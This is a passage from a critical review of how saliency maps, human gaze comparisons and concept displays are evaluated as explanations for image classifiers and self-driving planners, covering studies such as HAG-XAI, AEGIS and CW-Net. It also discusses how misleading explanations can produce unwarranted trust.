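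The more relevant figure here is the one in three papers that relied on examples alone, because a paper can test faithfulness without a user study, for instance by deletion and insertion. A user study may also ask only whether the maps look right, which adds more viewers to the argument from appearance but doesn't test faithfulness.

The best source for driving is the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues. It places most of its heat-map and attention methods in a group of 35 works that it calls auxiliary explanations. Its table lists no user study for any of these works, although its text mentions one that asked people to compare object-level with pixel-level explanations. The reviewers call the evaluation of such methods "usually cursory" but don't count how many papers relied on chosen pictures. In their examples, one paper on predicting risk supports its attention maps with a single interesting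 case, and another claims that an attention mask can make a planner safer and easier to interpret, without analysing either benefit.

### Ratings and hand-drawn regions

Researchers who want firmer evidence than their own impression can use three kinds of human data: viewers' ratings, regions that people mark in the image, and recordings of where people look. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared ratings with marked regions.

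Ten people per image drew round the areas they thought best explained the named object. Combining their drawings produced a graded mask, brightest where most people agreed. In pictures of animals, people tended to choose the face. The benchmark covers 1,100 photographs, but the experiments used 100 pictures of cats and dogs, with Grad-CAM maps of an image classifier. Each map's score was 1 minus its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the mask.

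Another 200 people then rated how well "the AI" explained the object in each picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with the scores from the graded masks and 0.268 with scores based on the plain outline of the animal. Agreement with the graded masks therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings, and agreement with the outline for about 7%, even though the masks and the ratings both measure plausibility and both came from ordinary viewers.

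Mohseni and colleagues found some of the reasons. Viewers gave lower ratings to maps from LIME, a method that colours blocks of pixels, than to the smooth maps from Grad-CAM, and the gap didn't match the scores from the masks. They were also more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that included some background. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both the masks and the outlines. Those pictures showed more than one animal, and the map marked only one of them. This seems inconsistent with viewers being more critical of omissions. Perhaps they notice when a map misses part of an animal but overlook a whole animal that is left unmarked.

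Tolerance of background errors is the most worrying of these biases for driving, because spurious cues are often in what viewers regard as background. If a map marks a pedestrian and a billboard behind her, a viewer with this bias will rate it well for including the pedestrian, even though the billboard may be what the planner depends on.

Marked regions avoid the bias towards smooth maps, but they can penalise faithful maps. The team trimmed every mask to the exact outline of the object to remove drawing errors, so any use of the surroundings counts as an error, even if the map shows it correctly. For example, a faithful map for the detector that used poles to find skis would score lower.

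A steering command has no object for annotators to outline. To explain a gentle right turn, one annotator might mark both lane lines, another the kerb, and a third the empty road ahead. A network can steer well by the kerb alone, but a faithful map of it would then look incomplete next to the annotators' combined markings.

Mohseni and colleagues assume that the explanations already match the model and state that their benchmark isn't meant to measure that match. A team that uses such a benchmark to choose a saliency method has to establish faithfulness some other way first.

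### Where drivers look

Eye movements show where drivers look, which can differ from what they use or notice, though they seem more objective than opinions because a camera records them. A driver can keep to a lane while looking far ahead, using lane lines seen only in the corner of the eye. A driver can also look at something without noticing it.

Drivers spend much of their time looking at the road ahead, which is near the middle of the picture. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, show how far this alone can carry a map. They trained a network to predict where drivers look and compared it with a fixed blob in the centre of the image. One of their measures was normalised scanpath similarity,

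$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{S(x_n) - \mu_S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the points people looked at, $S$ is the map, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are its mean and standard deviation. A high value means that people looked where the map is bright. The trained network scored 0.54, and the blob, which is the same for every scene, scored 0.52. Other measures separated them clearly. For example, the correlation with the recorded gaze was 0.46 for the network and 0.16 for the blob.

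A saliency map can therefore score as human-like on this measure just by being bright in the middle. Maps with the central bias that Motzkus and Bernhard found in GTRS would get credit for resembling a driver's gaze, so any comparison with gaze needs the central blob as a control.

Drivers also differ in where they look. In similar scenes, one of Zhuang and colleagues' participants looked mainly at the fence beside the road and another at the vehicle in front. The gaze network averages out these differences by predicting where most people look, but the average of two good drivers' gaze patterns may be one that neither used.

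Where people look also depends on their task. In seven of the eleven earlier driving data sets that Zhuang and colleagues list, the people whose eyes were recorded weren't controlling a car. Some watched video and imagined they were driving, and the AEGIS paper reports that passive viewing changes where people look. A map could therefore match the gaze of spectators better than that of drivers, and a team that used only the spectators' data couldn't detect the difference.

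### Do people's eyes explain a detector better than its own gradients?

Liu and colleagues' study is the most useful one here because it applied the same masking tests to human gaze as to saliency maps. They trained two detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 driving images. For two sets of 160 further images, they recorded the eye movements of 49 and 27 people who searched for cars, trucks and buses. Participants pressed a key when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked on a blank screen where they remembered the vehicles being. Liu and colleagues blurred the points participants had looked at by one degree of visual angle to make a human attention map for each image.

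FullGrad-CAM, the team's version of Grad-CAM with unaveraged gradients, computes

$$S = \sum_{m} \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)\Big).$$

Here $y^m$ is the detector's class probability for object $m$, $A^k$ is a feature map, $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and $\mu$ rescales each object's map to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at each of two cars, and the gradient of the first car's score is 0.8 at that car and 0 at the other. The gradient averages 0.4 over these two positions, so Grad-CAM gives both cars 0.4. FullGrad-CAM gives the first car 0.8 and the second 0. A variant called FullGrad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients.

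On both detectors, the new maps resembled human gaze more than Grad-CAM's did. In the masking tests, the human attention maps mostly did better than the gradient maps when the team restored image regions in order of importance, even though the participants knew nothing about the detectors. When the team deleted regions instead, the human maps also did better on YOLO-v5s, but the FullGrad-CAM maps did better on Faster R-CNN. The team discounts the Faster R-CNN result because that detector's maps are fragmented, which may distort the score.

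The data from Liu and colleagues support a more modest conclusion than the one they draw, which is that people and detectors use similar features, that gradient methods fail to capture them, and that gaze is therefore a justified benchmark.

A detector's confidence in a car depends mostly on the car's pixels, and people searching for cars look at cars. A map with a soft blob over each vehicle would therefore do well in these tests, however it was made. This shortcut doesn't work for a planner, because the task doesn't determine in advance which visible vehicles should affect the path.

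The blob's softness also matters. The team then built HAG-XAI, which adjusts how it combines gradients and activations until the maps resemble human gaze. It has only eight trainable parameters. Some set how much to blur the gradients and the finished map, and others set the weights of positive and negative values. A further step balances large and small objects. The table shows the results for YOLO-v5s, where higher is better in every column.

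| Steps used | Similarity to gaze | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Blurring only | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.691 | 0.566 | 0.084 |

Blurring alone accounts for more than 90% of the gain in each column. Choosing a blur width requires little knowledge of human attention. Song and colleagues showed with their rectangles that masking tests can give better scores to compact patches for reasons unrelated to the network. On Faster R-CNN, blurring alone raised the insertion score from 0.056 to 0.132, slightly above the full method's 0.129, but lowered the deletion score from 0.776 to 0.669.

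*Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the same project, adds two details that support the same conclusion. HAG-XAI's maps were more faithful than the human attention maps, so human gaze lost its advantage over gradients once the gradients had been blurred and reweighted. When only a small area was deleted, even unmodified FullGrad-CAM outperformed human gaze, because the gradient maps highlighted some specific features that the detector depended on and that human gaze had missed.

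Liu and colleagues also tested, image by image, whether maps closer to human gaze were more faithful. The correlation between similarity to gaze and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLO-v5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. For the deletion score it was −0.03 and −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so keeping only the most human-looking maps would have barely improved the faithfulness of the collection.

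The pattern holds even less well outside driving. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM scored better than FullGrad-CAM in both deletion (0.741 to 0.521) and insertion (0.109 to 0.004). It scored better even when the map had to explain one randomly chosen object, the task FullGrad-CAM was designed for. HAG-XAI did best in both tests.

The main result reversed on image classifiers, where human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's. Training saliency maps to resemble gaze made them more plausible but, in most cases, slightly less faithful. Instructions also affected the gaze maps. People who had to explain why an image belonged to a class produced more faithful maps than people who only had to name the class, presumably because someone naming a zebra can stop looking as soon as they have seen enough. A team that compares saliency maps with gaze therefore needs a reason from outside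 the classifier for the instructions it chooses.

### Training a driving agent on human gaze

HAG-XAI changes only the saliency map, not the detector. If a planner brakes for vans, a map trained to match human gaze could learn to show the van as less important than it is to the planner. The map would then be more plausible but less faithful, and the planner would be just as dangerous. Zhuang and colleagues instead used gaze to change the driving network itself.

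They recorded 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, through six scenarios of about five minutes each. The network that they trained to predict gaze then guided an agent that learned to drive by trial and error. The agent controls only the throttle and brake. It sees images in which colour marks the type of object, and it has an attention stage whose weights the team can compare with the predicted gaze. The training objective is

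$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\pi + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the ordinary driving objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises attention that differs from the predicted gaze, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$ penalises errors in predicting the time to a collision. The gaze penalty has a small weight, 0.05, and applies only to the first 500 training steps.

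In a simulated town that the agents hadn't trained in, the guided agent followed another car without a collision in 62% of trials, compared with 18% for the same network without gaze guidance. For left turns across traffic, the figures were 65% and 33%. The guided agent's attention also correlated somewhat better with predicted human gaze, at 0.43 against 0.24 in car following and 0.25 against 0.18 in left turns.

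The driving clearly improved, but it's less clear that human gaze was the cause. The team also tried guidance from class activation maps (a forerunner of Grad-CAM that needs no human data) and from random masks in four scenes where parked or passing vehicles hide a pedestrian or an oncoming car.

| Guidance | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 66% | 72% | 84% | 79% |
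| Class activation maps | 63% | 63% | 83% | 77% |
| Random masks | 23% | 43% | 72% | 65% |
| None | 21% | 59% | 75% | 70% |

The agents guided by class activation maps drove almost as well as those guided by human gaze, though their attention looked less human in all four scenes. In every scene, the gaze-guided agent's lead was smaller than the spread of its own results. Guiding the agent toward relevant objects early in training seems to help a lot, but making that guidance human-like seems to add little.

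None of this establishes that the guided agent's attention maps are faithful. The penalty applies to the attention weights, so a network can satisfy it without changing what information it uses. In the earlier example, two locations had attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and projected values of 0.1 and 2.0. If gaze favours the second location, training could swap the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and change the values to 0.4 and 0.5. The contributions would still be 0.08 and 0.40, but the map would look quite different. A real network can't freely make such changes for every image at once. The large change in driving also shows that the guidance affected more than the map, but the penalty alone doesn't ensure this.

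Zhuang and colleagues nevertheless treat the maps as showing why the agents acted as they did. During training, the guided and unguided agents both completed a left turn, with the guided agent's attention on the oncoming vehicle and the unguided agent's on the sidewalk. The team concludes that only the guided agent used the correct cue. As evidence, they cite success rates in the new town, which fell from 71% to 33% for the unguided agent but only from 71% to 65% for the guided one. That is good evidence that the unguided agent had learned something specific to the first town, but it doesn't show that the agent was relying on the sidewalk. Because the input consists of labelled regions in a simulator, they could easily have tested this by relabelling the sidewalk as road and checking whether the throttle changed.

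One of the guided agent's crashes shows how easily a reader who expects human reasons can find one in a map. The agent hit the car in front on a bend while its attention stayed on the corner. The team suggests that it may have been anticipating oncoming traffic. That is possible, but the same map would also fit an agent that had failed to detect the car.

The team also showed 80 people videos of three agents and asked them to rank the agents on how easy they were to understand, how well they met expectations and how confident the viewers felt about their safety. The guided agent got the best average rankings, which the researchers present as improved interpretability and safety. But the videos showed the driving as well as the attention, so viewers may have preferred the agent that drove better. Viewers' confidence also doesn't measure an agent's safety, for which the simulated success rates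 are much stronger evidence.

Once a network or map has been trained this way, its resemblance to human gaze is no longer useful even as a rough check on whether the map is faithful. The training directly produces the resemblance, so it would be there either way.

### When human judgement is the right measure

Researchers who test explanations on people can reasonably reply that explanations are meant for people. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms", and deleting pixels can't measure whether a person understands it. A perfectly faithful map of a planner with six cameras might be thousands of specks spread over dozens of images. Such a map would be useless on a dashboard, but only tests with people could establish that.

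*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* therefore rightly objects when developers claim, without asking anyone, that people will find a system easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim, as summarised by Nauta and colleagues, go further and hold that automatic measures work best after user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the class of model being evaluated.

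The reply holds for claims about people. If a carmaker claims that passengers can read its maps at a glance, passengers are the right judges, and blurring a speckled map to make it legible is sensible. But the reply doesn't hold for the claim that the map shows why the car braked. A carmaker that wants to make both claims can run masking tests first, then let passengers choose among the maps that pass. If passengers chose first, they might reject the only map that shows the van. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to optimise an explanation towards hiding undesirable attributes, and a designer who keeps smoothing a map until viewers are happy could do that without meaning to.

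Even when a map is meant to communicate, asking people how good it looks is a poor way to use their judgement. Mohseni and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' trust and acceptance didn't necessarily match how well they performed with a system, because people behave differently when they have a decision to make. A passenger may like a map that gives no hint that the car is about to fail to detect a cyclist. To find out whether a map communicates anything, researchers have to give people a task that depends on the map, such as predicting what the car will do next.

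## Do saliency maps help people predict what a network or a self-driving car will do?

Researchers distinguish subjective measures, such as questionnaires about trust and satisfaction, from objective measures of what people can do with a saliency map. In driving, useful objective measures would test whether people can predict what the car will do in a new scene, spot an error, and take over in time.

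### Predicting an image classifier

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a network that names the objects in photographs. Each participant saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven of them and whether it would report a horse in the other seven. Each new photograph came with 12 similar ones from the training data to help with the prediction. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three.

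Half of the participants also saw a map, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, beside each of the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the study tested whether maps of past cases teach people something they can apply to a new one. An engineer faces the same problem when predicting what the car will do at an unfamiliar junction after studying maps from recorded drives.

Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The maps did not change how confident participants felt.

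Even 60.7% is lower than the 71% a participant would have scored by always predicting that the network would report the animal. The network reported it in ten of the 14 new photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. It had also reported the animal in nine of the 12 examples, which gave participants some reason to make that prediction. But they didn't know the mix of cases, and the team had left out photographs that were easy to predict.

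Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted it would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures for how often participants correctly predicted the network's errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These figures apparently cover only the participants who saw maps. If so, participants without maps must have predicted about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, and the maps made almost no difference where the network was right. The small overall benefit would then have come mostly from the misses, which a safety driver most needs to anticipate, but people who saw maps would still have predicted fewer than half of them. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn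 that they did not design the study to compare these kinds of case.

When a network misses an object, the error is hard to learn from because the saliency map usually marks very little. If the object is a horse, the map can show what counted towards "horse", but not what the network would have needed to find it.

The maps had a much larger effect on what participants noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, those who saw maps mostly named things a map can mark, such as a horse's legs, tail or outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they named, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background and colours.

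Someone who notices the legs still doesn't know how much the output would change if the legs were hidden, or whether other features could make up for them. Alqaraawi and colleagues also suspect that maps draw attention away from properties that have no particular location, such as contrast and lighting. For example, an engineer who has looked at hundreds of maps that highlight lane lines may predict that the car will manage wherever there are lane lines, and not think about the low sun that washes them out.

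### When ratings, performance and metrics disagree

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of measure on the same maps. The researchers divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into three groups and showed each group maps from one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. The participants answered questions about their trust and satisfaction. They also estimated an image classifier's accuracy on different classes of image, and the researchers recorded the participants' errors in judging its classifications. The researchers then scored the maps with mathematical metrics for faithfulness, stability when the image changes slightly, conciseness, and overlap with the labelled object.

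| Kind of measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | No difference between the methods |
| Participants' understanding of the classifier | Grad-CAM best |
| Mathematical metrics | Guided Backpropagation best |

The questionnaires gave no reason to prefer any of the methods, and the method that scored best on the metrics was not the most useful to people. Some metrics did correlate with how well participants understood the classifier, but Kares and colleagues describe the relationship as often counterintuitive. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and perform best with it, but neither prediction was correct.

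Guided Backpropagation is also the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, which makes its success on the metrics less surprising. A map that mostly traces an object's edges could be stable, concise and well placed over the object without depending on anything the network had learned. It would then score well on three of the four properties for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

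The study found no difference in trust, but it may have missed a small one, because its power calculation called for 174 participants to detect a small to medium difference. All three groups saw maps, so the study ranks Grad-CAM above the other maps but doesn't show that it is better than no map. Earlier research doesn't settle this. Kares and colleagues cite a study in which Grad-CAM helped people predict the outputs of one classifier but not of two others. Measures of faithfulness in that study also failed to indicate which maps would be useful.

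However, ratings and performance can agree. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the most important parts of a photograph. These parts came from one of four sources: where other people had looked, what other people had outlined, a Grad-CAM map of an image classifier, or a map from XRAI, which marks connected regions. In the first two experiments, participants had to identify what the photograph showed, and the team measured reaction times and errors. In the third, participants rated the quality of the selected areas.

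People could easily recognise indoor scenes and landscapes from the parts that Grad-CAM selected, but had trouble with photographs of single objects. With XRAI, they recognised single objects easily but had trouble with indoor scenes and landscapes. The ratings followed the same pattern as performance. The team then gave the same fragments to the classifier. Its results mostly matched people's on which of the computed selections were usable, but differed strikingly for the selections based on human attention.

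The agreement between ratings and performance is less surprising here than it would have been in the study by Kares and colleagues. Someone who can recognise a lighthouse from a fragment has good reason to rate that fragment highly. People trying to predict what a classifier will do can't tell directly whether a map has helped them, unless someone tells them whether they were right.

Recognising a scene is also a different task from predicting what a network will do. Anyone could identify a pedestrian from a fragment that shows her, even if the planner was braking for the van next to her. The experiments by Müller and colleagues therefore show which maps let people recognise a scene, and that this may differ between an open road and a single traffic sign. They don't show whether the maps help people predict what the network will do.

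### A car that displays concepts

The most direct test of whether an explanation helps people predict what a real self-driving car will do used a display other than a saliency map. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) studied a planner from the robotaxi company Motional. The planner takes a list of the road users, map and route from a separate perception system, rather than camera images. It generates several candidate paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest-scoring one.

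The team replaced the scoring layer with two new ones and called the result CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. The first new layer turns the planner's internal description of each path into concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second computes the score from these concepts alone. The car then follows path number

$$\hat{i} = \arg\max_i\; R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big),$$

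where $h$ summarises the scene, $\tau_i$ is candidate path $i$, $E$ combines the two, $C$ produces the concepts and $R'$ the score. A dashboard showed the probabilities of the concepts for the chosen path as percentages. In simulation, the altered planner drove within 1% of the original on every measure.

A safety driver then tried the car on a closed course. In three situations, the display contradicted the driver's explanation of what the car was doing.

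| What the car did | Driver's first explanation | What the display showed | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car moved again once the driver had steered it away from the parked cars |
| Braked beside a traffic cone | The cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | The car braked in the same place without the cone |
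| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had allowed for the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, and a backup system stopped the car |

The third case is the most important for safety. The planner was choosing paths that would have hit cyclists, although anyone watching the car would have concluded that it could handle them. After noticing the low percentage over several runs, the driver began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. The paper describes no comparable runs without the display, so practice or nerves could have contributed to the change. But repeated safe stops would normally make a driver less cautious, which suggests the display was responsible.

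Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because every decision passes through the concepts. This is a stronger guarantee than a post-hoc map offers, but a concept's percentage may still have no effect on the decision. Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" is at 60% both for the path that brakes and for the path that continues. If the last layer adds up weighted concepts, this one contributes equally to both scores and can't affect the choice between them. The dashboard would still show 60%, because it displays only the chosen path. The viewer sees the percentage but not how the next layer uses it, which is also true of attention weights.

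Removing the cone showed that it wasn't necessary for the stop. The team could have tested whether the stopped-vehicle concept was necessary by lowering only that concept's value and checking whether the planner's output changed from stopping to continuing.

The concepts were also often wrong about the road. On recordings it had not trained on, fewer than one in four of the concepts CW-Net reported matched the recorded label (a precision of 23%). A wrong concept can still be a faithful explanation, as it was beside the cone, where the planner reacted to a vehicle that didn't exist. But a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may look for the vehicle instead of doubting the planner.

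### What the online studies measured

To check the result with more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. One group saw the CW-Net explanation and the other saw a generic one. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation. Average agreement was far lower in the CW-Net group (3.37) than in the generic group (5.46).

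This measures whether people gave up a particular belief, not whether they could predict what the car would do. The belief was wrong in all three situations, so any explanation that contradicted it would have improved the result. For example, a made-up display that gave the weather as the reason for the stop beside the cone might also have lowered agreement that the cone was responsible. A third group shown plausible but false concepts would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being correct.

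The version that *Nature* published on 2 September 2026 also reports online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. CW-Net significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in these studies, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two of them. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed responses from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, and the improvement extended to surprising events. Neither account gives the size of the improvement.

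Speed and steering make a better control than a generic sentence because they also give people information they can use to predict what the car will do. But a person was driving the car in the recordings, so participants didn't see how the planner handled the consequences of its own choices, and they didn't have to take over the driving. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether the display reduces crashes.

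In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the researchers and an engineer at Motional, presents the cyclist case as evidence that such explanations make cars safer to supervise. He has an interest in the product, but he acknowledges that the planner was an early experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps probably made the display look more useful than it would on a mature planner, where a safety driver might watch the display for weeks before noticing a fault.

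### Why this is not evidence for heat maps

CW-Net's success is no reason to expect a dashboard heat map to work, because neither the generic explanation nor the speed and steering information was a saliency map.

The three situations suggest that a heat map would have worked well in some and badly in others. The planner receives a list of objects, so the team could have removed each object in turn and coloured it by how much its removal changed the path. The parked cars by the pick-up zone would probably have lit up. The cyclist would have stayed dark, since the planner had no way to take him into account, and an alert driver could have drawn the same conclusion from that as from the low percentage. There was no vehicle beside the cone to colour, so the map would have marked whatever made the planner behave as if there were one, and the driver would have had to guess what the planner was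 treating it as.

Two of the driving studies discussed earlier showed people saliency or attention maps. However, the Nagoya team's participants judged the maps and the road rather than the network, and Zhuang and colleagues' viewers only ranked the driving agents. Neither result shows whether a passenger with a heat map would trust the car too much, or whether a safety driver with one would take over sooner.

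Any test of whether saliency maps help people predict what a self-driving car will do should be timed. At 20 metres per second, a safety driver who looks at a monitor for a second and a half travels 30 metres without watching the road. According to The Rundown, the CW-Net team found that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and warned that a display in a production car must not distract. A heat map that covers several cameras and changes with every frame could take longer to read than three numbers, though it might still help an engineer who can pause the recording.

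### Unwarranted trust

A display can raise trust and make supervision worse. This could happen if a car would fail at 10 of 100 junctions, but the saliency map marks the other road users at every junction, whether or not the planner is responding to them.

| | Takes over where the car would fail | Takes over where the car is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Driver without the map | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Driver with the map | 5 of 10 | 4 of 90 |

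The driver with the map makes 14 fewer needless takeovers and would probably report more trust and a more comfortable ride, but leaves five failures uncorrected instead of three. The map would look like a success if researchers used only a questionnaire, or even if they counted all takeovers together.

Research outside driving gives reasons to take the risk seriously. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with help from a classifier. Highlighting words in the reviews raised people's trust in the classifier's predictions, even when the words were picked at random. In another study that Alqaraawi and colleagues cite, doctors who received a fuller explanation from a diagnostic system relied on it too much, although they knew it could be wrong.

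Maps don't always raise trust. A review cited by Kares and colleagues found that only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanations or random ones reported an increase. Maps can also lower trust appropriately when a model is flawed. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted it less after seeing maps that marked the snow. However, everyone had first seen the predictions without maps, so seeing the same mistakes again may have contributed to the drop in trust, and snow is a very easy wrong cue to recognise.

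Maps can also make people trust a network too little. Müller and colleagues cite research in which maps that made no sense to people led them to distrust a network that performed well. They also cite two studies in which maps did not help people classify photographs, whether the marked areas were highly relevant or completely irrelevant. Those people probably relied on the photograph itself, as a driver might rely on a clear view of the road. Irrelevant maps could still do harm in a car, because the person supervising it has to judge the planner as well as the road.

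A study can detect unwarranted trust by showing some participants misleading maps. If they trust the car as much as participants with faithful maps do, their trust comes from having a map, or from how it looks, rather than from the information in it. A misleading map borrowed from a different scene tests only whether people notice an obvious mismatch. A harder test uses a map that highlights a pedestrian when masking has shown that the planner is braking for a van. To notice this error, participants would need to see several scenes, including some with a pedestrian and no van, and find out each time what the car did.

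The study also has to ask about trust in the map and trust in the car separately, as Kares and colleagues did. A false map of a good planner should lower trust in the map, but it doesn't make the planner worse. The study therefore needs a good planner and a faulty one, each with faithful maps, misleading maps and no maps. Faithful maps help if people rely on the good planner more and the faulty one less than they would without a map. If reliance rises equally for both planners, the maps are only reassuring people.

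*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* already provides part of the procedure. Its participants watch a one-minute video of a simulated car that either finishes its highway drive or crashes, then predict the car's behaviour in four tasks. Researchers could add faithful and misleading heat maps to such a task and compare participants' predictions with their ratings. To measure takeovers safely, they would also need a driving simulator, because a participant who believes a misleading map may crash.
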